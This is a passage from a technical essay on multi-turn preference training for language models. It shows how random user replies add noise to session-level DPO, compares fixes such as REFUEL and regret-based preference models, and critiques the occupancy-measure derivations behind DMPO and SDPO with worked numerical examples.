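$N(\tau)$ is the transition-noise term, which Xiong and colleagues label term (C). Each summand measures how much better or worse the reply was than the average reply to that message. $V(s_1)$ cancels as before, but the difference $N(\tau^w) - N(\tau^l)$ stays in the log-odds, and session-level DPO has no corresponding term.

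Xiong and colleagues bound the size of the term. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the conditional variance of the next state's value at turn $t$, then with probability at least 0.9

$$|N(\tau)| \le 4\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sigma_t^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

They say only that this follows from simple mathematics. Chebyshev's inequality is enough to prove it if each variance is averaged over histories, since the summands have mean zero and are uncorrelated. The bound depends on how much the possible replies differ in value. Uncertainty about how a user will phrase a thank you adds nothing to it, while uncertainty about whether the user will supply a crucial file adds a lot. If every turn has the same variance, the bound grows with the square root of the number of replies.

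The bound limits the noise in a trajectory but not how far the trained policy ends up from the optimum. Xiong and colleagues call M-DPO "only valid upon deterministic transitions", which rules out conversations in which a person or another language model replies.

### A risky and a safe opening

The noise has mean zero, but it doesn't average out over many comparisons, as a small example shows. The numbers are an original calculation, not a result from any of the papers.

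Let $\beta = 1$ and suppose a model can open a conversation in a risky or a safe way. The reference policy picks each with probability 0.5. After the user replies, the model has only one possible final turn, so that turn's log-ratio is zero. The risky opening leads to a utility of 6 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. The safe opening always leads to a utility of 1.

The Q-values of the openings are 1.5 and 1, so the optimal policy favours the risky one by log-odds of 0.5. The noise term is $6 - 1.5 = 4.5$ after a lucky reply and $0 - 1.5 = -1.5$ after an unlucky one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the risky conversation beats the safe one at a rate of

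$$\tfrac14\,\sigma(6-1) + \tfrac34\,\sigma(0-1) = \tfrac14(0.993) + \tfrac34(0.269) \approx 0.450.$$

The session-level loss can fit only one margin to all these comparisons, whatever the user replied. The loss is lowest when that margin equals the log-odds of 0.450, about −0.20, so training makes the model favour the safe opening. Changing $\beta$ does not help, because it divides both 0.5 and −0.20 by the same number.

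The table compares the outcomes of several ways of training. The last column gives the multi-turn objective, expected utility minus the KL penalty.

| Policy | Log-odds of the risky opening | Probability of the risky opening | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.281 |
| Reference | 0 | 0.50 | 1.250 |
| Session-level DPO, Bradley-Terry labels | −0.20 | 0.45 | 1.220 |
| Session-level DPO, higher utility always wins | −1.10 | 0.25 | 0.994 |
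| DPO on the whole transcript, replies included | 3.62 | 0.97 | 0.915 |

All three trained policies score below the reference policy. The fourth row applies to datasets like ETO's, where the better result wins every comparison. In those datasets, the risky conversation wins a quarter of the time, and the error grows.

The last row is for the case where the loss also covers the user's words and the reference policy predicts those words correctly. The model can then fit every comparison exactly by raising the probability of lucky user replies. This makes the risky opening look far better than it is, because the model can't control what the user says in a real conversation. Masking the user's replies removes this error but not the other one.

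The masked loss errs because the sigmoid flattens out at large utility differences. A utility advantage of 5 already wins 99% of comparisons, so a rare large success counts for little more than a rare moderate one. Suppose instead that the risky opening led to 4.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, which also averages 1.5. The fitted log-odds would be 0.09, which is too small but has the right sign, as it does whenever the randomness is symmetric around the average.

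Skew in the other direction is more worrying, because an agent trained with this loss could learn a habit that usually works slightly better but occasionally fails badly. Suppose an opening leads to 2 with probability 0.9 and to −10 with probability 0.1. Its average is 0.8, which is worse than the safe opening, but it wins 66% of comparisons and the loss favours it by 0.65.

All of this counts as error only if the goal is to maximize expected utility. If the goal is to win comparisons, the safe opening is better, since it wins 55% of them. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) works with win probabilities of this kind. In its multi-turn version, replies are random, an oracle compares the two final states, and Q-values give earlier turns credit for the expected long-term result. The paper implements only the single-turn version and leaves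 the multi-turn version to future work.

### Estimating the noise

Xiong and colleagues propose to estimate $N$ for each trajectory and add the difference to the DPO margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}\rho_t^w - \beta\sum_{t}\rho_t^l + \hat N(\tau^w) - \hat N(\tau^l)\Big).$$

A separate value network, trained on the Bellman equations, estimates the value of each state, and sampling several replies to the same message gives an estimate of the average. In the example, the correction is 4.5 after a lucky reply and −1.5 after an unlucky one. Adding it to a fitted log-odds of 0.5 reproduces both preference rates, $\sigma(5)$ and $\sigma(-1)$, so the correction works when the estimates are exact.

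$V$ is hard to estimate. It is defined in terms of the utility, which the preference data were supposed to reveal, so the trainer needs a reward model or some other way to learn the two together. The trainer also needs a source of fresh replies, since a logged conversation contains only one reply to each message. Errors in the network's estimates directly change the margin. If the network estimates the value after a lucky reply as 4 instead of 6, the fitted log-odds fall from 0.5 to about 0.06.

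Xiong and colleagues did not build this version, and they concede that it blurs the line between direct preference learning and ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Their theoretical analysis does cover random replies, but for a different algorithm. That algorithm estimates the utility function and the reply probabilities by maximum likelihood and then plans with both, whereas M-DPO estimates neither.

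### Comparing conversations that share a beginning

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid the extra network by collecting different data. Their method, REFUEL, starts from a state partway through a conversation and samples two turns, $a$ and $a'$, from the current policy $\pi_k$. The same policy then finishes both conversations, with a simulated user replying, and a reward model scores the two results as $R$ and $R'$. The difference $R - R'$ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference between the two turns' Q-values under $\pi_k$. REFUEL fits the next policy to it by least squares:

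$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\rho(a) - \rho(a')] - [R - R']\big)^2\Big],$$

where the log-ratios are relative to $\pi_k$ (Gao and colleagues write $1/\eta$ for $\beta$). The normalizer cancels because both turns start from one state. The luck averages out because the best least-squares prediction is the mean of the target. In the example, the target is 5 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, with a mean of exactly 0.5.

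So the squared error is essential. If a trainer turned the same pairs of scores into preference labels and applied the DPO loss, the answer would again be −0.20 or −1.10, because sharing a beginning removes only the randomness before the compared turn. Gao and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the shared beginning and the unbiased estimates let REFUEL use any single-turn RLHF optimizer. Averaging several continuations before labelling helps. With four continuations per opening and Bradley-Terry labels based on the averages, the fitted log-odds rise to 0.33.

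REFUEL also pursues a somewhat different goal from DPO. Its penalty is for departing from the previous round's policy, so a second round in the example would add another 0.5 to the log-odds, and further rounds would move towards always taking the risk. Its guarantee accordingly concerns expected reward alone. After $K$ rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of a comparison policy by no more than the order of

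$$\frac{T}{\sqrt K} + T\sqrt{C_s\,C_a\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average squared error in predicting differences of Q-values. $C_s$ measures how much more often the comparison policy visits a state than the policies in training do, and $C_a$ measures how much more often it picks a given turn there. The theorem allows random replies, but it assumes that training starts from a uniformly random policy and that both ratios are finite, so it gives no guarantee about strategies that the model never tries.

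This approach requires fresh conversations in every round, a reward model, and someone or something to reply. Gao and colleagues point out that returning a language model to an earlier state is trivial, since it only has to reread the partial conversation. A live customer or a shop that has already shipped the order is harder to reset. The estimates are also noisy. In the example, a trainer would need about 108 pairs of continuations to reduce the standard error to half of the true difference.

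Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL on conversations of up to five turns that opened with prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. They trained Llama-3-8B-it and used Llama-3.1-70B-it to simulate the user. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts. The figures in the table are percentages of comparisons won. REBEL is the single-turn regression method that REFUEL extends.

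| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last turn, after the model's own earlier turns | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO on a random turn, after earlier turns from the dataset | 57.4 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL on a random turn, after earlier turns from the dataset | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of luck, because they differ mainly in the loss. In these rows, random replies follow the compared turn, and regression beats classification by 1.5 points. In the three settings that train only on the last turn, no reply follows, and the differences between regression and classification are −0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 points. The theory predicts this pattern, but with 500 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the pattern could easily be chance.

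Most of REFUEL's advantage probably comes from training on conversations that the model itself started, and Gao and colleagues explain it the same way. In a second experiment they fixed the user's questions in advance, so chance differences in the questions could not favour either conversation in a pair. REFUEL still won, with 82.8% against 80.2% for the best alternative on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 79.6% against 73.4% on UltraInteract. None of the baselines was session-level DPO, so how much random users harm that loss remains untested.

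### Assuming that people judge decisions

The third repair keeps the loss but changes the assumption about preferences. Perhaps people compare how well the model chose at each turn and disregard the outcome. Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed a preference model based on regret, which they define for each action as $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, the expected reward lost by taking it instead of the best one. In their model, people tend to prefer the trajectory with less total regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between return and regret with a lottery. Winning gives a higher return than losing, but the regret of buying the ticket is the same either way because it was a bad choice in expectation.

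With a KL penalty, the corresponding quantity is the optimal advantage $Q - V$, or $\beta\rho_t$. If preferences follow the sum of the advantages, then

$$P(\tau^w \succ \tau^l) = \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}\rho_t^w - \beta\sum_{t}\rho_t^l\Big),$$

and the session-level DPO loss is exactly right. $Q$ already averages over the possible replies, so the noise term never arises. Nothing has to telescope either, and the trajectories need not share a prompt or run to the end. Cutting conversations short, which Ma and colleagues do to equalize lengths, would be harmless under this assumption.

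Hejna and colleagues built Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) on this idea in 2023. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) summarizes CPL as rewarding randomness in the policy instead of penalizing departures from a reference, so the advantage becomes $\alpha\log\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on randomness. The loss adds up the log-probabilities of each segment's actions and compares the sums. This plain loss has many equally good solutions, some of which put too much probability on actions absent from the data. CPL therefore multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a factor $\lambda$, which weakens the penalty on rejected actions. The loss corresponds exactly to the preference model only when $\lambda = 1$.

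When replies are deterministic, return and regret give the same preferences between finished conversations with the same prompt. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves this equivalence for text generation, where each token fixes the next state. When replies are random, the two models differ. In the example, an annotator who follows the regret model prefers the risky opening 62% of the time, even when shown a conversation in which it failed.

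Cho and colleagues argue that regret needs a further correction. The optimal advantage assumes that the best policy takes over after each action, whereas a weaker policy may have produced the rest of the trajectory. A promising opening can then look bad because of clumsy later turns, and training mistakes this for bad luck. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch. They replace $Q^*$ by $Q^\pi$, the value of the action when the policy $\pi$ that generated the data continues, and rewrite the negative regret as

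$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\,\bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s_t, a_t),$$

where $\bar D$ is the expected discounted sum of later KL divergences between the two policies. Trainers must therefore record which policy wrote each trajectory, which they can do for their own models' samples but usually not for human-written ones. Cho and colleagues report improvements on simulated control tasks, not on language models. And $Q^\pi$ still averages over random transitions, so their model also requires annotators to discount luck.

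### Do annotators discount luck?

The study usually cited for the regret model, by Knox and colleagues, found that regret predicts human choices better than the reward collected within a segment. All its tests used deterministic environments, so it can't show what happens when the user or environment replies at random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that in deterministic environments, regret equals the change in expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in a segment plus the value of its end state minus the value of its start state. The two differ when transitions are random, because only the change in expected return includes luck.

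Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the two against each other in a simple driving game. The player loses one point per move, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Entering a tunnel sends the vehicle to another tunnel at random, which is worth the risk only when the vehicle is far from the goal. Each group had ten participants, who learned the rules and then each compared 50 pairs of short paths.

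In the control group, which answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", the change in expected return predicted 67.8% of choices and regret predicted 65.9%. A gap of about two points on at most 500 answers is too small to show which model predicts better. The two models also make the same prediction wherever chance plays no part, so these overall figures are weak evidence about the pairs where it does. The result is compatible with people either discounting luck or rewarding it.

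Asking people to judge the decision did not clearly help. When they were asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", regret predicted only 61.2% of their choices, though the drop was not statistically significant. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to bring answers closer to the change in expected return, but it significantly improved the fit of the regret model instead.

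Training seemed more promising in the deterministic version of the game, where teaching people the regret model raised the model's accuracy from 68.8% to 75.4%. But the lessons taught participants to pick the path with the highest possible final score from where it ends, which amounts to comparing paths by their change in expected return. In a game with tunnels, the same lesson would teach them to include luck when they judge a path.

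In much agent data, a program assigns the labels from the result, as in the maths and ETO experiments. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* also uses winning and losing episodes, and trains with multi-turn DPO because it takes less computation. When the environment is random, labels based on the result partly reflect luck, so the regret assumption fails by construction. Trainers can then average the results of several continuations before labelling a pair, or fit the scores by regression, as REFUEL does.

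## How does the occupancy-measure derivation work, and where does it fail?

DPO penalizes the model for changing what it writes in each state, while DMPO penalizes it for changing how often it reaches each state. Shi and colleagues make this switch so that a single constant can replace the state-dependent normalizers. But they get a single constant only because their solution assumes the model can freely choose how often it reaches each state. In a conversation, the model can reach a state only through the turns and replies that lead to it. A derivation that includes this constraint reintroduces a value for each state, so the final loss is correct only where those values cancel, as they did for session-level DPO.

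### The occupancy measure and the flow constraint

For conversations of $T$ turns, the discounted occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The sum adds up the probabilities that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at each turn. Shi and colleagues number the turns from 0. The discount $\gamma$ makes later turns count for less, and the factor in front makes the measure sum to one. With two turns, the first gets about half of the total weight when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and two-thirds when $\gamma = 0.5$.

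The policy can change how each turn's share is divided among states and actions, but it can't change the share itself. More generally, a distribution over state-action pairs is some policy's occupancy measure only if it satisfies the flow constraint at every state:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a conversation starts in $s$. The constraint sets the occupancy of a state equal to what starts there plus what flows in from earlier turns. In a conversation the second sum has at most one term, because a full history has only one possible predecessor. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the constraint for endless processes, without the normalizing factor. They cite two older results showing that the non-negative functions that satisfy it are exactly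 the valid occupancy measures, and that each belongs to exactly one policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$.

### Why imitation learning matches occupancies

The idea of constraining occupancies comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy on an expert's trajectories. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, teaches the policy to predict the expert's action at each state the expert visited. Supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories is behavioural cloning for language models. Its known weakness is compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it has no training examples and is likely to make another mistake.

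Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, bound the damage. Suppose that the average KL divergence between the expert and the cloned policy, measured at the expert's states, is at most $\epsilon$. The cloned policy's expected return then falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt\epsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If instead a divergence between the two occupancy measures is at most $\epsilon$, the shortfall is of the order of $\sqrt\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor that depends on $\gamma$ is 10,000 in the first bound and 100 in the second. Xu and colleagues also construct a small environment in which cloning really does this badly, up to a constant. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same contrast between a quadratic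 and a linear bound.

The bound is linear because expected return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so policies with similar occupancies must have similar returns. Making the occupancies similar is the hard part, and a given $\epsilon$ is a stricter requirement for occupancies than for actions. Xu and colleagues therefore do not claim that occupancy matching is better overall.

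Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, matches occupancies by trial and error. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would be useless with limited data, because the policy would have to avoid every pair missing from the expert's sample. In conversations, nearly all possible pairs are missing.

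Shi and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues as a reason to prefer an occupancy constraint, but the advantage doesn't clearly carry over to DMPO. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes imitation as a special case of the general problem, with all rewards set to zero and the expert's occupancy as the reference. DMPO's reference is the occupancy of the fine-tuned model, so with zero rewards the solution would be the fine-tuned model itself, including its compounding errors. GAIL also runs the policy and corrects it in the states it reaches, whereas DMPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

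Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that strays from the expert's path and then picks an action that brings it back. In their setup, the agent can't return to that path, because its state is the full history, which now includes the detour. It might still reach a similar situation and recover, but that depends on how the network generalizes. They also infer from DMPO's improvement over the fine-tuned model that it reduces compounding error. Session-level DPO also improved on that model in the same comparison, so the improvement doesn't show that the occupancy constraint was responsible.

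### From the objective to the loss

DMPO starts from the objective

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big).$$

The first term is the discounted return, scaled by the same factor as the occupancy measure. The second penalizes differences between the two policies' occupancies. Shi and colleagues say that, as in single-turn DPO, it is straightforward to show that the optimum is

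$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac1Z\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Since $d$ is one distribution over all state-action pairs, one constant $Z$ normalizes it. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta\log Z.$$

They next apply the Bradley-Terry model to the discounted sums of these rewards. Each trajectory then contains $\beta\log Z$ multiplied by $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$, which is $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. To make the two trajectories' shares equal, Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's sum by this number, using its own length. They assume, in other words, that preferences depend on a weighted average of each trajectory's rewards:

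$$P(\tau^w \succ \tau^l) = \sigma\big(\bar r(\tau^w) - \bar r(\tau^l)\big),\qquad \bar r(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,r(s_t,a_t)}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

Each average contains exactly one $\beta\log Z$, and the subtraction removes both.

What remains are ratios of occupancies, which seem to require knowledge of the environment. But the chance of reaching a particular history and then acting is a product of the model's and the environment's probabilities. The environment's cancel as in session-level DPO, along with the discount, so

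$$\log\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)} = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the log-ratio of turn $k$. (The formula that Shi and colleagues print for $d$ leaves out the probability of the current action $a_t$. This must be a slip, because their final loss requires it.)

The occupancy ratio at turn $t$ thus includes the log-ratios of all the turns up to $t$. The first turn's log-ratio appears in the ratios for every turn and the last turn's in only one. Collecting the terms gives the DMPO loss:

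$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\phi(t,T_w)\,\rho_t^w - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\phi(t,T_l)\,\rho_t^l\right),\qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\gamma^{T-t+1}\big)}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With three turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the turn weights $\phi$ are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. In code, the loss differs from session-level DPO only in these weights.

### A solution that no policy can produce

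The derivation of the claimed optimum omits the flow constraint, which limits how a policy can distribute its occupancy over states and actions. The Gibbs form may therefore be unattainable. In single-turn DPO, the model can always attain it because it can give the possible responses any probabilities that sum to one.

Suppose a conversation has two turns and $\gamma$ is close to 1. The first turn has one action, with no reward. The second has two actions, which the reference policy picks equally often. One earns a reward $r$ with $e^{r/\beta} = 3$, and the other earns nothing. The reference occupancies are then about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The formula multiplies them by 1, 3 and 1, which gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, and then divides by their sum, $Z = 1.5$.

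| State-action pair | Reference policy | Claimed optimum | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second turn, rewarded action | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Second turn, other action | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/8 |

Every conversation has one first turn and one second turn, so every policy spends half its time on each. No policy can match the claimed optimum, which spends one-third of its time on the first turn and two-thirds on the second. The formula increases the second turn's share because the reward is there, without requiring a first turn for every second turn.

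The rearranged formula for the reward fails too. The first turn's occupancy is the same for every policy and its reward is zero, so $\log Z$ would have to be zero. The rewarded action's probability would then have to be three times its reference value of one-half, or 1.5, which is impossible.

The error appears even with one turn if there are several prompts. The formula shifts occupancy towards prompts where high rewards are easy to get, even though the model can't choose its prompts. Single-turn DPO avoids this by giving each prompt its own $Z(x)$.

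Renormalizing the claimed optimum at each state gives the policy $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$, and the only reward it uses is the current turn's. In the two-turn example, this policy still gives the rewarded action the correct probability of 3/4, because nothing follows the second turn. When an early action affects later rewards, the policy ignores that effect.

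### Imposing the constraint brings back a state value

The standard way to maximize under a constraint is to add a Lagrange multiplier for it, a price on violating the constraint. The flow constraint applies at every state, so there is one multiplier per state, which we can call $V(s)$. It measures how much the objective would gain from a little more occupancy flowing into $s$. The function to maximize becomes

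$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\left[r(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{d(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}\right] + \sum_s V(s)\left[\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a') - \sum_a d(s,a)\right].$$

The occupancy $d(s,a)$ appears twice in the second sum. It adds to the outflow from $s$, at price $V(s)$, and to the inflow at the next state, at price $\gamma V(s')$. Setting the derivative with respect to $d(s,a)$ to zero gives

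$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac1Z\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Nachum and Dai (2020) published this solution in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* four years before DMPO, for infinite-horizon processes with $\beta = 1$. Its exponent has two terms that DMPO's formula lacks, the values of the next state and the current state. The constant $Z$ is no longer essential, because adding a suitable amount to $V$ at each turn makes $Z$ equal to 1. The normalization then comes from the values, which depend on the state.

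In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the state before the second turn has value $\ln 2$. Subtracting this value from the exponents halves the weights of the two second-turn actions, from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5. Their occupancies become 3/8 and 1/8, so the second turn again makes up half of the total. The first turn's state also has value $\ln 2$, so the two values cancel in the first turn's exponent and its occupancy stays at one-half.

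The policy follows from the same formula:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]}{\beta}\right).$$

The solution has the same form as the soft Q-learning solution, but its $V$ differs from the earlier soft value. Because the penalty is on occupancies, $V$ also depends on how much more often the new policy reaches the state than the reference policy does.

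To find $V$, we can eliminate $d$ and solve what remains, the dual problem. For this objective with $\beta = 1$, Nachum and Dai give it as

$$\min_V\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[V(s)] + \log\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\Big[e^{\,r(s,a)+\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]-V(s)}\Big].$$

The dual problem has no constraints, and a trainer can estimate it from logged trajectories of the reference policy. Sikchi and colleagues derive a more general version, called dual-V, that covers a family of divergences besides KL. They show that several published algorithms for learning from logged data are instances of dual-V or of a companion problem that uses Q-values. All of these methods must learn a value function, and the ones for reinforcement learning also need observed rewards, which preference data lack.

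The value function is also difficult to learn. The expected value of the next state is inside an exponential, but a log usually contains only one reply to each message. Nachum and Dai warn that, for a closely related objective, treating the one observed outcome as the full distribution introduces a bias. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the unstable training of XQL, one of the dual-V methods, to the large gradients of its exponential loss.

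### When the loss is exact despite the derivation

In a closing discussion, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their optimum "may not always be feasible", because the next state is built from the current state, the action and the reply. They are describing the flow constraint. They conclude that "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" in multi-turn dynamic environments, and that DMPO is a good approximation that is exact in many cases. They don't say which cases or estimate the error in the others.

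Their pessimism about other losses is too strong. If rewards are observed, the dual problem is itself a loss whose solution gives the optimal policy, even when replies are random. Their optimism about their own derivation also goes too far. For the claimed optimum to satisfy the flow constraint, every turn before the last must have a reward of exactly

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_{t+1})\,e^{r(s_{t+1},a)/\beta}$$

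for every state $s_{t+1}$ that could follow it. In the example, this would require a first-turn reward of $\beta\ln 2$. The three weights would then be 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the formula would give the right occupancies of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. There is no reason for real rewards to satisfy this condition.

In Shi and colleagues' tasks, the reward comes only at the end and lies between 0 and 1. The left side of the condition is then zero before the last turn, so $e^{r/\beta}$ must average 1 over the reference policy's final actions. Because the reward is never negative, $e^{r/\beta}$ is always at least 1, so the claimed optimum is correct only if the reference policy never earns any reward.

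The loss is more robust than the formula behind it. Suppose that the history determines each reply and that every conversation has the same number of turns. Setting $Z = 1$, the corrected solution gives

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)} + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

with $V = 0$ after the last turn. Multiply turn $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and add up the turns. The values telescope as they do in the soft Bellman derivation, and only $V(s_1)$ remains, which belongs to the shared prompt. The DMPO margin then equals the difference in scaled discounted return, and the loss is lowest at the true optimum of the occupancy objective. So there is a case in which DMPO is exact, but the reason is that state-dependent values cancel, which Shi and colleagues had ruled out at the start. Whether the occupancy objective, with its heavier weights on early turns,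 is the one a developer wants is a separate matter.

This argument requires both deterministic replies and conversations of equal length. If replies are random, a transition-noise term remains, as in session-level DPO. If lengths differ, the occupancy measure still requires a single $T$. Padding the shorter conversations with a final state, as Xiong and colleagues do, would make all the lengths equal. DMPO instead scales each trajectory by its own $T$, although the objective does not.

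### Two objections from SDPO

Ma and colleagues raise a different objection to the derivation in an appendix to the SDPO paper. They say DMPO applies the discount twice, once inside the occupancy measure and once in the Bradley-Terry sum, and that the second discount should be removed.

This objection is mistaken. The discount inside the occupancy measure is the same for both policies and cancels in their ratio, so only the discount in the Bradley-Terry sum remains. That one is also necessary, for the same reason as in the discounted soft Bellman derivation. Without it, the sum of the rewards leaves behind

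$$V(s_1) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=2}^{T}V(s_t).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a tenth of every later state's value stays in the sum. DMPO also reduces the weight of later turns by more than the discount does. With five turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the last turn's discount is 0.66 but its weight is 0.16. The extra reduction comes from accumulating log-ratios, because the last turn enters only one occupancy ratio.

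Their other objection, that DMPO normalizes for length without proving that this is allowed, is correct. The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about how people choose, and dividing by length changes that assumption. If one conversation has two turns and total utility 1, and another has five turns and total utility 2, the model with totals predicts that people prefer the longer one 73% of the time. With $\gamma$ close to 1, DMPO's normalization turns the totals into averages of 0.5 and 0.4, and the prediction falls to 47.5%. Shi and colleagues choose this version because it removes $Z$, and they give no evidence that people judge conversations this way.

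The derivation is also presented as an explanation of why length normalization helps in SimPO, a single-turn method that divides a response's log-probability by its length. But in a single-turn comparison both responses share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels without normalization, and the benefit in SimPO must come from something else.

### SDPO's equal-length repair

To build their equal-length segments, Ma and colleagues find the turn where the worse session went wrong, sample new continuations from that point, and select a segment of the best one. They then take a segment of the worse session with the same number of turns. The copies of $\beta\log Z$ cancel without a length correction, and Ma and colleagues call the resulting loss rigorous.

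However, their derivation starts from the same occupancy objective and claimed optimum as DMPO, so it also ignores the flow constraint. It removes the constant $Z$, which was not the real difficulty, but leaves out the state values.

The loss they arrive at doesn't follow from their equations either. It gives every turn in the segment equal weight:

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t}\big(\rho_t^w - \rho_t^l\big)\right).$$

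But their rewards are still logarithms of occupancy ratios, and each logarithm contains the log-ratios of all turns so far. The turns before the segment are the same in both sessions, so they cancel. In a three-turn segment, the first turn appears in three occupancy ratios, the second in two and the third in one, so direct substitution gives weights of 3, 2 and 1. These are three times DMPO's weights when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Ma and colleagues also repeat the slip in the formula for $d$. Taken literally, their version would give weights of 2, 1 and 0, and a one-turn segment would produce no training signal.

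The equal-weight loss may still be a good choice, but it needs a different justification. It is session-level DPO applied to part of a conversation. Ma and colleagues write that they have found no theory for segments of unequal length, but the soft Bellman derivation already allows them. That derivation doesn't cover Ma and colleagues' own data, because they often cut segments short and use another language model to supply the replies. For such data, the equal-weight loss is exact if the preferences follow regret.

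## What does DMPO's loss actually optimize in a conversation?

In a conversation, DMPO's occupancy constraint amounts to a policy constraint. It penalizes the same departures from the reference policy as session-level DPO, but less at each successive turn. With the penalty in this form, the soft Bellman equations lead directly to DMPO's loss, without occupancy measures or the constant $Z$. The derivation is sound if the history determines each reply and if, after the first turn, the model does not affect how many turns remain. The results that follow are original calculations unless credited to a paper, and a short literature search found no published version of these calculations.

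### The occupancy penalty, turn by turn

The state is the full history, so it shows how many turns have passed, and any state-action pair can occur at one turn only. Its occupancy is the probability of reaching it, multiplied by that turn's fixed share of the total weight,

$$c_t = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t-1}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

As in Shi and colleagues' derivation, the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancies is the sum of the log-ratios up to turn $t$. The KL divergence between the occupancies is the average of this sum under the new policy:

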